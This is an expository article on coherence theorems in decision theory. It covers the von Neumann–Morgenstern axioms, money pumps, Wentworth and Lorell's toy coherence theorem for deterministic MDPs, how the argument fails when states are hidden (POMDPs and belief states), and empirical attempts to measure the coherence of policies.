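# Coherence and utility representation for agents that cannot see the whole state

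## Utility, coherence and hidden states

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. Decision theory uses such functions to describe agents, from people to robots. An agent maximises expected utility if it always chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Not every agent can be described this way, and representation theorems give conditions on an agent's preferences under which it can. Coherence theorems link the lack of a utility function that describes the agent to a fault in its behaviour, such as ending up with less, by its own standards, than it could have had.

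The cleanest coherence results assume an agent that sees the whole state of its world. A state is a description complete enough to determine, together with the agent's next action, the probabilities of what happens next. Someone solving a Rubik's cube sees the whole state, but a poker player can't see the opponents' cards, and a doctor can't see an illness that no test has yet identified. Researchers disagree about how much of the theory still holds when an agent sees only part of the state, and some of the disagreement comes from using the same phrase for different claims.

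### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a representation theorem on which much of the later work builds. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one prize, and a prize may itself be a further lottery. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

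- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third lottery into both A and B, at the same odds, never changes how the agent ranks them.
- **Continuity:** if B stands between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some mixture of A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.

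An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent ranks every lottery $L$ by its expected utility,

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that $L$ gives to outcome $O_k$.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example to show how utilities can be derived from preferences. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then vary the odds in a lottery between those two until the person is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If we assigned Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5 instead, Bangkok would get 4, and the ranking of every lottery would stay the same. The utility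 function is therefore unique except for its zero point and unit.

Ranking gambles by their averages requires numbers that capture more than the order of the outcomes. An even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, so it ranks above an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so it now ranks above the first.

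People do break the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais found the standard case against Independence in the 1950s. One version uses a hundred numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random. One option pays 2,400 dollars whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure 2,400. If both options instead pay nothing on those 66 tickets, the choice is between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, and many of the same people switch to the 2,500. Because the change is the same in both options, Independence implies that nobody should switch, and no assignment of utilities to the three sums of money yields both choices. Decision theorists disagree about whether the people or the axiom is at fault.

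The theorem concerns only preferences between lotteries at one time, and does not cover sequences of choices, learning or behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such one-off problems static, in contrast to sequential problems, where the agent faces several choice points and may gain evidence between them. Ulysses' case shows why the difference matters. He would most like to hear the sirens unrestrained and then sail home. But he expects that once he hears them he will want to stay, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast, even though he ranks that outcome lower. To predict that he would do this, an onlooker would need to know both his ranking of the outcomes and his forecast of his own later choices.

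Preference is usually distinguished from choice, though some economists work with revealed preference, which an observer infers from what the agent chooses among the available outcomes. Completeness then follows almost automatically, since an agent facing two options has to do something. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent can lack a judgement about some pairs of outcomes. For example, it may have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. Its preferences are then incomplete. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) distinguish this from indifference in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Indifference requires a comparison, as when a person finds that an apple and a banana would satisfy them equally, and a person who cannot weigh justice against mercy has not made one.

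### Two claims under one name

Writers on AI safety use "coherence theorem" for two claims that need separate names.

The *dominance claim* is that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if no utility function represents it. A strategy is dominated if, by the agent's own preferences, it is never better than some available alternative and sometimes worse. The standard example is the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off than if it had refused them. Suppose an agent holds A and prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, which violates Transitivity. It swaps A for B, then B for C, then pays a small sum to swap C for A. It now has A again but less money, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

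The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve trades or losses, so it does not contain the dominance claim. Deriving that claim from the axioms requires a separate argument that violating each axiom leads to loss. The argument needs premises about what the agent knows and how it plans, and critics hold that no theorem supplies all of it.

The *optimality claim* is about policies, which are rules that give the agent's action from the information it has. John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a small version in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, without using trades or an adversary. In their setting, each action has one certain result, and utility depends only on the final state. A policy reverses its own revealed preferences when it can reach either of two final states and sometimes heads for one, sometimes for the other. If chains of such reversals connect all the final states, the policy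 can be optimal only under the trivial assignment that gives every final state the same value.

The restriction to final states matters because, if utility may also attach to the steps along the way, one can always choose rewards that favour whatever the policy does, making every policy optimal for something. Wentworth and Lorell therefore insist that coherence is about utility "over some specific stuff". The restriction also makes the two claims distinct. A policy that is not optimal for any non-uniform values of the final states may still maximise a utility function over the whole path. The dominance claim gives no reason to expect any loss from such an agent, because a utility function does represent it.

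### Markov decision processes, with and without a view of the state

Behaviour over time needs a model of its own, and the usual one is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from four parts:

- $S$, a finite set of states;
- $A$, a finite set of actions;
- $T(s, a, s')$, the probability that state $s'$ comes next if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
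- $R(s, a)$, the reward the agent can expect at once for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

The probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the action. At each step the agent observes the present state directly, then acts. It tries to maximize its expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted. Wentworth and Lorell's setting is the special case in which the transition function $T$ is deterministic and all reward comes at the end (final-state utility).

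A policy for an MDP can be a function from states to actions. If the process stops after a fixed number of steps, the policy may also need to depend on how many steps remain, because the best action on the last step often differs from the best action when many steps remain. If the process never ends and rewards are discounted, some policy that depends only on the state is optimal from every starting state. The agent doesn't need to remember its past, because once it knows the current state, nothing about the past would improve its forecast.

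A partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, keeps those four parts and adds two more:

- $\Omega$, a finite set of observations;
- $O(s', a, o)$, the probability that the agent receives observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

The state still drives what happens, but the agent receives only the observation. In Zhu (2026), *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, the probability of an observation depends only on the current state, and the agent gets one observation before its first action. This formulation suits problems with a single choice.

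What the agent has to go on is now its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far:

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

A policy for a POMDP takes a history and gives a probability for each action. It cannot take the state as an input, so it gives the same probabilities in any two states that have produced the same history, however much the difference between them matters to the agent.

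A policy that uses less than the full history usually performs worse. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot that navigates an office building with a map and unreliable sensors. If it reacts only to its latest observation, it does the same thing at every junction that looks the same, and it can get stuck in a loop. Choosing randomly among several actions helps a little, because it gives the robot some chance of acting correctly in each of the places it confuses. Remembering where it has been helps more, but it doesn't need to store the full history. It can condense that history into a belief state, which is the probability of each state given its actions and observations so far.

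### Not knowing what will happen and not knowing where one is

A robot can be uncertain about what its actions will do and about what state it is in. Sometimes it tries to move forward and stays put, or turns too far. Sometimes its sensors register a corridor as a corner. An MDP can model any amount of uncertainty about the effects of actions but assumes that the present state is known, whereas a POMDP can model both kinds of uncertainty.

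The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies directly when an agent is uncertain only about the effects of its actions. If the agent knows that it is in state $s$, each action $a$ is a lottery over next states $s'$ with probabilities $T(s, a, s')$. If the agent does not know $s$, the same action can be a different lottery in each possible state, so the agent has no single lottery to rank without probabilities for the states themselves. The theorem cannot provide these because it takes all probabilities as given.

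Decision theorists draw a similar distinction between choice under risk, where the probabilities are given, and choice under uncertainty, where the agent has to rely on its own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit. She may have excellent weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how far to trust them and whether they apply to that day. Other representation theorems, most notably Leonard Savage's of 1954, derive both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, but they need further axioms.

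An agent may see its surroundings perfectly but not know the rules that govern them. Zhu points out that history stays useful to such an agent, because past transitions are evidence about how the environment works. The unknown rules can also be counted as hidden state. A full description of the state has to determine the probabilities of what happens next, so it must include any unknown rule that affects them, and the agent does not see that part.

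### Two doors

A problem with a single choice shows the difference between the models. A prize is behind either the left door (state L) or the right door (state R). The agent opens one door, and the episode ends in one of two final states, "prize" or "empty".

| | Agent opens left | Agent opens right |
|---|---|---|
| **State L** | prize | empty |
| **State R** | empty | prize |

The doors always work, so there is no uncertainty about effects. In the visible version, the agent sees L or R before it acts. In the hidden version, it sees two closed doors in either case, so its history when it chooses is that one uninformative observation.

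The visible version allows four deterministic policies: always open left, always open right, open the door with the prize, and open the door without it. The hidden version allows only the first two. Randomized policies in the hidden version lie between these two, and the probability $q$ of opening left specifies each one.

Final-state utility here consists of two numbers, $u(\text{prize})$ and $u(\text{empty})$. "Prize" is only a label, so an agent may prefer "empty". The prize is behind the left door with probability $p$. The set-up doesn't specify $p$ or whether the agent has any estimate of it.

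### Four views and three questions

Researchers can accept these definitions and still disagree about how much of a coherence result holds when the state is hidden. Wentworth and Lorell write that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof" of their theorem, because the proof assigns values to earlier states and that no longer makes sense. They consider the hidden case an interesting open problem. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a method that seems to fix this by replacing the state with the agent's belief state, so that the agent faces an MDP again.

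Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made an objection that hardly depends on whether the agent can see the whole state. AI Impacts restates it in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*: whatever an agent does, some utility function rates that history above every other, so coherence alone rules out no behaviour. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo found Shah broadly correct but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had made it. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in the two definitions he had used. Bowling and colleagues observe that a reward that depends on the entire history requires complete memory of it, and that an agent with limited memory and computation may be unable to compute it. A utility function can then describe an agent that is unable to use it.

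These views differ on three questions. The first is whether an agent that does well in a world it only partly sees must have some model of the hidden part. Zhu takes the middle position that an agent can learn a policy without an explicit model of the world, but often has to capture parts of one implicitly to act effectively. The second is whether an observer who sees only an agent's choices can distinguish what it believes from what it wants. The third is whether a money pump still counts against an agent that did not know which trades were coming, or at what odds.

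## Coherence when the state is visible

Wentworth and Lorell believe that coherence limits the behaviour of any agent that steers towards distant outcomes. If an agent acts now to bring about a much later outcome, its choices have to be consistent with one another, and an observer can sometimes tell that they aren't without knowing the agent's goal. Part of this view is a theorem for agents that see the whole state.

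*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* compares coherence to the physics of electric fields. For any field one could draw, some arrangement of charges would produce it, so knowing that something is an electric field rules nothing out. In a vacuum, away from the charges, the field must obey much stricter equations. The charges correspond to the things an agent directly cares about, and coherence constrains the agent's choices at a distance from those things.

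### Checking values without knowing the goal

Wentworth set out an earlier version of the argument in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (April 2024). He begins with a program that computes the Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, and stores its results in a table, or cache. Three neighbouring entries might be 3, 5 and 8. If a fault changes the 8 to an 11, the error is visible from those three entries alone, because 3 and 5 don't add up to 11. Wentworth calls a table coherent if every small group of entries satisfies the relation it should.

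He then applies the idea to a game. A player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is a multiple of 5, or apply a rule that halves an even number and turns an odd number $n$ into $3n+1$. A move that would take the number outside this range does nothing. The player scores points only for the final number, and any number may be worth any amount.

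The player can solve this game by working backwards. After the last turn, the value of a number is the points it earns. One turn earlier, its value is the highest value among the numbers the player can move to, and the same rule applies at every turn before that:

$$V(S,T) = u(S), \qquad V(S,t) = \max_{S' \text{ reachable from } S} V(S',t+1).$$

Here $T$ is the final time, $u(S)$ is the utility of ending in state $S$, and $V(S,t)$ is the best final utility the agent can still get from $S$ at time $t$. The right-hand equation is the Bellman equation for problems in which all the reward comes at the end. For example, the player can go from 23 to 23, 25, 22 or 70, so the value stored for 23 at turn 5 must equal the largest of the values stored for those four numbers at turn 6.

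The goal appears only in the left-hand equation, which covers the final moment. So someone with the table of values can check every earlier entry without knowing how many points each number earns. A learned table could easily fail this check. Wentworth's example is a person who hears that spreading some message is very important and comes to value spreading it, whether or not that serves anything else they want.

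An agent whose values fail the check can still maximise a utility function over final states, so Wentworth's conclusion that it does not is slightly too strong. For example, doubling every value for a single turn breaks the Bellman equation but leaves the options in the same order, so the agent makes the same choices. A safer test is whether any table of values that satisfies the equation would produce the agent's choices.

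Some choices fail this test too. Suppose an agent can always keep what it has, but it always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. If the agent always moves to the more valuable option, a carrot is worth more than a cookie, a pizza more than a carrot, and a cookie more than a pizza. A cookie would have to be worth more than itself, so no table fits these choices.

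That conclusion assumes that the agent chooses at random between options of equal value, so a consistent choice reveals a strict preference. If the agent may break ties in any way, the cycle shows only that the three foods have equal value, and the agent could still care about other things. But under this rule every policy fits a table that gives everything the same value, so the test can rule out a policy only if it excludes that table.

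### The theorem and its proof

The August 2024 theorem uses the lenient rule for ties and covers deterministic MDPs with final-state utility. A policy counts as optimal if it makes a best choice from every state at every time, including states it would never reach from its actual starting point. The policies that are optimal only when every final state has the same utility are exactly those whose inconsistent revealed preferences link all the final states.

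To see why such links force constant utility, assume that a policy is optimal for some utility function $u$:

1. Compute $V$ backwards from the final states, as in the number game. The policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a next state with the highest available value.
2. Find two states from which the agent can move to either A or B, where the policy goes to A from one of them and to B from the other. Choosing A requires $V(A,t) \ge V(B,t)$, and choosing B requires $V(B,t) \ge V(A,t)$. The two values must be equal.
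3. Let $F(A,t)$ be the final state that the policy reaches from A. Because the policy is optimal, $V(A,t)$ is the utility of that final state, and the same holds for B. So $u(F(A,t)) = u(F(B,t))$.
4. Combine these equalities. If X must equal Y and Y must equal Z, then X must equal Z. If the chains reach every final state, $u$ is constant.

Conversely, every other policy is optimal for some utility function that isn't constant. We draw an arrow from X to Y whenever the policy ends in X from a position where it could have ended in Y. The policy is optimal for $u$ exactly when $u(X) \ge u(Y)$ for every arrow. If arrows lead from X to Y and back, perhaps through other final states, X and Y must have equal utility, so we put them in the same group. A cycle of arrows can't pass through different groups, because all the states on it belong to the same group. We can therefore order the groups so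 that every arrow between them points from a higher group to a lower one. If we number the groups from the bottom up and use those numbers as utilities, the policy is optimal, and the utilities aren't all equal unless there is only one group.

For this to work, circles of arrows have to count as inconsistent preferences, as Wentworth and Lorell note in their proof of the converse. The agent with the cookie shows why. If it can only keep its food or make the one swap, it never faces the same pair of foods twice, so it never reverses a choice, but its three choices still force three values to be equal.

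The utilities from this construction contain little information. Any other numbers in the same order would work, and if no arrows connect two groups, either can be given the higher utility. A deterministic world has none of the lotteries that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem uses, so choices reveal only a ranking, and often only part of one.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a policy of always staying put. Suppose an agent can travel between any two of three towns, X, Y and Z, at each step but never moves. If it starts in X, it ends in X although it could have ended in Y or Z, so X must be worth at least as much as either. The same reasoning applies to Y and Z, so all three must have the same value. An agent that preferred to end in X would have to leave when it started in Y.

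There may be nothing wrong with this agent. It might dislike travelling, or want to end wherever it began. A utility function over final towns can't express these preferences, because they are about the journey or about how the final town relates to the starting one. The theorem shows only that the agent isn't steering towards any particular town.

The visible version of the two-door problem works the same way. Always opening the left door wins the prize in state L and misses it in state R, although the agent could have reached either outcome from both states. This policy is optimal only if the agent doesn't care about the prize. The proof requires the agent to see which state it is in. When the doors hide the prize, the same policy may be the best one available.

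### Rewards before the end

The Bellman equation shows why the theorem needs final-state utility. With a reward $r(S,a,t)$ for taking action $a$ in state $S$ at time $t$, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(S,t) = \max_a \left[ r(S,a,t) + V(S',t+1) \right],$$

where $S'$ is the state that follows. Now choose any policy and any table of values at all. Set the reward for the policy's own action to $V(S,t) - V(S',t+1)$, and make the reward for every other action low enough that it does worse. The equation then holds everywhere and the policy is optimal. A comment under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* derives step rewards from an arbitrary value table in much this way. Wentworth accepts the consequence, remarking that short-term utility maximisation is consistent even with the behaviour of a rock.

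The theorem can allow some reward before the end. In the discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a reader asked about an agent that cares about the state at one intermediate time as well as the final one. The reply was that the result extends to sparse rewards, provided there are long stretches without reward between them. Coherence constrains the agent's choices within those stretches.

Many agents care about the distant future but also about other things. One commenter describes Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour at every step, so his final bank balance doesn't explain all his choices. Wentworth and Lorell's general claim therefore needs qualifying, because their theorem applies strictly only to agents that care about nothing but the final outcome. It applies to Bob only to the extent that the final outcome outweighs everything else he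 cares about.

Another commenter objected that the theorem assumes too much because it starts with utilities over outcomes, whereas coherence theorems usually start with preferences and derive a utility function. The objection is only partly right, because the converse builds a utility function from the agent's choices. But the theorem gives no reason to expect an agent's choices to depend only on final states. Someone in the thread replied that any system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave approximately as if it maximises utility over things far away. The commenter still saw a large step from having long-term plans and preferences to being a maximiser.

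### Small errors and random transitions

A version of the theorem for approximately optimal policies shows how far the result applies to an agent like Bob. Suppose that from every state a policy gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable final utility. If the policy reverses its choice between A and B, their values no longer have to be equal, but they can differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an answer to the complaint that coherence theorems concern only perfect optimisers.

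Each arrow from X to Y now means that Y can be better than X by up to $\varepsilon$, and these errors add up along a chain. If $k$ arrows lead from the worst final state to the best, and their utilities differ by $G$, then $G \le k\varepsilon$, so the policy must lose at least $G/k$ from some state. The agent that always stays put has a direct arrow between every two towns, so $k = 1$ and it loses all of $G$ when it starts in the worst town. A policy whose inconsistencies form a chain of 50 arrows might never lose more than $G/50$ from any one state.

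The same reasoning applies to Bob. Suppose the total honour from any course of action is worth at most $\delta$ to him. Then he will never give up more than $\delta$ of final utility for it, so his policy is within $\delta$ of optimal for the final state alone. He can reverse himself only between outcomes nearly equal in value. If honour matters to him as much as being free of debt, $\delta$ is large and the theorem hardly constrains his choices.

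Random transitions change the result in a different way. The value of an action becomes an average over the states that might follow:

$$V(S,t) = \max_a \sum_{S'} T(S,a,S') \, V(S',t+1).$$

If the policy reverses its choice between two actions, the actions must still have equal average utility, but the final states they can lead to need not. Suppose an agent sometimes takes Y for certain over an even gamble between X and Z, and sometimes takes the gamble over Y. This requires $u(Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}u(X) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(Z)$, which utilities of 0 for X, ½ for Y and 1 for Z satisfy. In the deterministic world, every reversal made two final states equal in utility, but here all three can differ. On the other hand, the choices here give more information about the utilities, because they depend on how far apart the outcomes are as well as how they rank.

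Wentworth and Lorell consider random transitions easy to add and a narrow kind of uncertainty. However, the onlooker needs to know the transition probabilities. If they are unknown, Wentworth has suggested asking whether any set of probabilities would make the agent's values satisfy the Bellman equation. This test is easier to pass because the onlooker may choose the probabilities that best fit the agent's values.

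### Worlds where paths never merge

The proof needs different routes that lead to the same choice, and some worlds have none. Suppose the agent always starts in the same place and the possible paths form a tree, branching but never rejoining. A deterministic policy then reaches one final state. If that state has utility 1 and all the others have 0, the policy is optimal from the start. Even if the policy has to be optimal at every fork, a suitable utility function exists, because the policy eliminates some final states at each fork and never has to compare the same two again. A commenter pointed out this exception, and the reply conceded that it was "technically correct".

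The exception can matter a lot for language models. Researchers often describe text generation as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). Once two texts differ at some token, adding more tokens can't make them the same, so the paths never merge. A comment under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* concludes that every language model is coherent in this environment, and calls that conclusion unsatisfying.

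Any deterministic MDP turns into a world of this kind if its states record their own history. One reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* imagined a building with a front door and a side door, both leading to prize rooms A and B. A policy that goes to A from the front and to B from the side is inconsistent. But if the states record which door the agent used, reaching A from the front is a different outcome from reaching it from the side, and the policy can be optimal if the agent gets a bonus for walking straight ahead. The result therefore depends on which outcomes count as the same, and the objection that some utility function fits any behaviour relies on being free to treat any outcomes as different.

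The same difficulty arises in physics. The fundamental laws are reversible, so a complete description of the world in 2050, down to every air molecule, would contain a trace of everything anyone had done before, and no two paths would lead to the same state. The commenter who raised this thought it was an irrelevant technicality, because many paths lead to the same result as far as anyone can measure. For example, someone who cares only about what is written in a ledger in 2050 can do anything for 25 years and then alter the ledger.

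The reply was that an MDP requires the agent to observe the entire state at every step, and no real agent observes air molecules, so a proper treatment would need POMDPs. This limits where the theorem applies. Paths merge only if the description of the state leaves out details of the past, but a full state must include everything relevant to what happens next. The theorem fits best where a short description meets both conditions, as on a game board or in a small simulation.

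### Measuring coherence in small worlds

The theorem sorts policies into those that fit some non-constant utility and those that don't. In *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) tried to measure how coherent a policy is. They allowed rewards on every step, which makes every policy optimal for some reward function, and looked at how often a policy is optimal when rewards are random.

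Their definition compares two ways of generating a policy. Uniform policy sampling picks an action at random for each state. Uniform reward sampling gives each transition a random reward between −1 and 1, then picks at random among the policies that are optimal for those rewards. The coherence of a policy $\pi_0$ is the ratio

$$C(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{reward sampling})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{policy sampling})}.$$

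A score of 1 means the policy is just as likely to arise by chance as by optimising a random reward. The ratio is hard to calculate directly because any particular policy is optimal for very few reward functions. The researchers instead generated equal numbers of policies by each method and trained a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives probability $q$ that a policy came from optimising a random reward, then $C = q/(1-q)$ by Bayes' theorem, so a probability of 0.9 means a coherence of 9.

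They tested this on 10,000 random deterministic MDPs, each with ten states and four actions, where one action in every state leads back to that state. In the main experiment, the researchers gave rewards to only a random subset of the transitions, to favour simple goals. The most informative feature was how often a policy got stuck repeating a single state; the more often it did, the less likely it was to have come from optimising a reward. Policies that visited states with more exits were more likely to have come from optimising a reward. The researchers interpreted this as coherent policies tending to keep their options open.

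The always-stay-put policy would do badly on this measure, which agrees with the theorem. But the evidence comes from tiny worlds, and the classifier relied on hand-picked features. It could not distinguish policies optimised for sparse rewards from those optimised for rewards on every transition. In MDPs with random transition probabilities, optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so the classifier had little to detect.

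Wentworth commented that the work measured the wrong thing for long-range goals. He proposed checking whether a policy fits any values that satisfy the Bellman equation with no per-step reward. A policy that moves from A to B when it could stay at A, and from B to A when it could stay at B, fails his check. With per-step rewards, the same policy could be optimal because both moves bring high rewards.

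Ngo accepted the point and suggested a measure for regions of an MDP that contain no reward, where only the exits matter. A coherent policy should take the shortest path to whichever exit it chooses. For any two exits, there should be some number of steps $k$ such that the policy always prefers one unless the other is at least $k$ steps closer, and these comparisons should rank all the exits. A coherent policy could still leave by different exits from different starting points, since several exits might be almost equally good.

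*Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, a follow-up from April 2024, made partial progress towards this. It used Taxi, a simple simulation of a cab that collects and delivers passengers. The classifier learned to distinguish 50 policies trained on rewards at terminal states only from 50 trained on rewards for every transition. It then gave lower scores to policies in which the experimenters had changed 70 to 80 actions, so that the cab got stuck in loops. But the scores of agents trained on the normal Taxi task began to fall after about 10,000 episodes, although longer training should, if anything, make a policy more goal-directed. The post acknowledges that the classifier may not be measuring coherence robustly.

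Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, extended the method to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, applying the training signal to one, ten or all of the tokens in each sequence, as a rough analogue of sparse and dense rewards. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations correctly ordered them by how many tokens carried the signal, even when the models had been fine-tuned on a different set of problems. This is evidence that the training signal leaves a detectable trace. The experiment did not test whether the models were pursuing distant outcomes.

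Other measures start from a known reward. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes one that falls towards zero as a policy takes more random actions and so becomes less optimal. An agent that pursues a goal consistently but badly would score low. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, separate coherence from optimality by measuring how far a policy departs from the choices that would be best given its own future behaviour.

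The paper's example is a race in the mountains. The ridge path leads to a fork where one branch reaches the finish quickly and the other ends in a chasm. The forest path always reaches the finish but is slower, so it counts as a success with probability ¾. Suppose the runner chooses each path in proportion to its chance of success, calculated as if later choices were random. The ridge then has a chance of ½ and the forest ¾, so the runner takes the ridge two times in five. But the runner has failed to anticipate its own choice at the fork, where the same method always picks the safe branch and the ridge is therefore certain to succeed.

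Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not rule out this runner's policy. The race is a tree with one starting point, and the policy is optimal if every finish is worth the same and the chasm is worth less. Karwowski and Douglas can call the policy incoherent because they take the reward as given. Correcting the forecast raises the chance of taking the ridge to four in seven, which makes the policy coherent by their definition. The runner's chance of success then rises from 85% to about 89%, but always taking the ridge would raise it to 100%.

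## Beliefs in place of hidden states

When an agent can see where the prize is, always opening the left door is optimal only if the agent doesn't care about winning. If the prize is instead hidden, and is behind the left door with probability 0.6, always opening left wins 60% of the time, always opening right wins 40% of the time, and choosing at random wins at a rate in between. Always opening left is then optimal for an agent that wants the prize. The policy still wins in L and loses in R, but we can no longer infer from this that the agent is indifferent to winning.

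If the prize is behind the left door with probability $p$, the two policies differ in expected utility by

$$EU(\text{left}) - EU(\text{right}) = (2p-1)\,[u(\text{prize}) - u(\text{empty})].$$

So the better policy depends on the odds as well as on what the agent wants.

### Where the proof breaks down

Wentworth and Lorell can infer preferences from an agent's moves because an agent that sees the state knows where each action leads. An agent facing two closed doors can choose only an action. The same action leads to the prize in state L and to an empty room in state R, so the agent has not chosen between those two outcomes.

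*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* gives several reasons why the proof collapses. The most basic is the loss of the value function over earlier states. If the prize is worth 1 and an empty room 0, the proof assigns a value of 1 to both L and R, because each has a door that wins. But no policy available to the agent is certain to win in both. Let $b(s)$ be the probability of state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the chance of winning by opening door $a$ in state $s$. Then

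$$\sum_s b(s)\,\max_a Q(s,a) = 1, \qquad \max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a) = 0.6.$$

In the first expression, the agent chooses a door separately for each state, which it can do only if it knows the state, while in the second it chooses one door for both states. The proof uses values of the first kind, which overstate what an agent can get when the prize is hidden.

The agent may also use the world to store information. In the theorem's setting, it has no memory apart from the state. Suppose it sees someone put the prize behind a door, then has to leave the room and come back. Before leaving, it could chalk a mark on the winning door. An agent that always sees the whole state would have no use for the mark. The mark helps an agent that will see only the doors, but only if it will later open the marked door. The best way to mark the doors depends on how the agent will respond to marks, and the best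 response depends on how it marks them. The proof's backward calculation requires solving the last step before any earlier one, which is impossible here because the best last step depends on the earlier marking.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that deriving a Bayesian agent would require giving it memory separate from the state, so that its choice could depend on everything that came before without the agent having to record it in the state. They would also like to derive both the agent's probabilities and its values from its behaviour. The version with a fully visible state and deterministic outcomes has no probabilities.

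### Replacing the state with a belief

Control theorists and operations researchers have long handled much of this problem by planning with belief states. Karl Johan Åström described Markov decision processes with incomplete information in 1965, and Smallwood and Sondik developed a method for solving them in 1973. Sinha and Mahajan (2024) call planning with belief states the traditional approach in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*.

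After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $o$, an agent with belief $b$ calculates a new belief $b'$ with Bayes' theorem:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum in the numerator is the probability of arriving in $s'$, given the old belief and the action. The agent multiplies this sum by the probability of receiving the observation in $s'$. It then divides by the overall probability of the observation so that the probabilities in the new belief add up to 1.

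Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look the same. When the agent tries to move east, it goes east with probability 0.9 and west with probability 0.1. If a wall blocks the way, it stays where it is. At first the agent thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the three squares that aren't the goal. After trying to move east and not seeing the goal, it gives the first, second and fourth squares probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result, these become 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent has learnt a good deal about where it is, even though it saw the same thing both times.

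A correctly calculated belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else about the agent's past would improve its forecast of the current state. The agent should therefore take the same action after any two histories that lead to the same belief, if it has the same number of steps left. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) also shows that any update rule that always produces the correct belief must agree with the Bayesian update at every belief the agent can reach. This follows almost directly from the definition of a correct belief, so it isn't an independent argument that agents have to be Bayesian.

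The Bellman equation returns with beliefs in place of states. When utility depends only on the final state,

$$V(b,T) = \sum_s b(s)\,u(s), \qquad V(b,t) = \max_a \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a,b)\,V(b^a_o,\,t+1),$$

where $b^a_o$ is the belief that results from taking action $a$ and observing $o$. The maximum is now outside the average over hidden states, so the agent has to pick one action for all the states it can't tell apart. If there are rewards along the way, the agent adds the average reward $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$ at each step. An agent that follows the best policy for this new MDP and updates its beliefs correctly also behaves optimally in the original POMDP.

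Replacing hidden states with beliefs deals with three of the four difficulties. There is a value function again, although it applies to beliefs. The belief serves as a memory separate from the state. A chalk mark can still be useful, but an agent that remembers its own history can choose each later action from its belief at that point. The probabilities are still missing, because the method takes them as given. It uses an agent's beliefs and utilities to work out what the agent should do, whereas a coherence theorem has to start with what the agent does and find utilities that could explain it.

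### What it is worth to look first

Beliefs also explain actions that would otherwise seem pointless. Suppose the agent can look behind the doors before choosing. If it doesn't look, its best chance of the prize is 0.6. If it looks, it finds the prize on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.4, and wins either way:

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.$$

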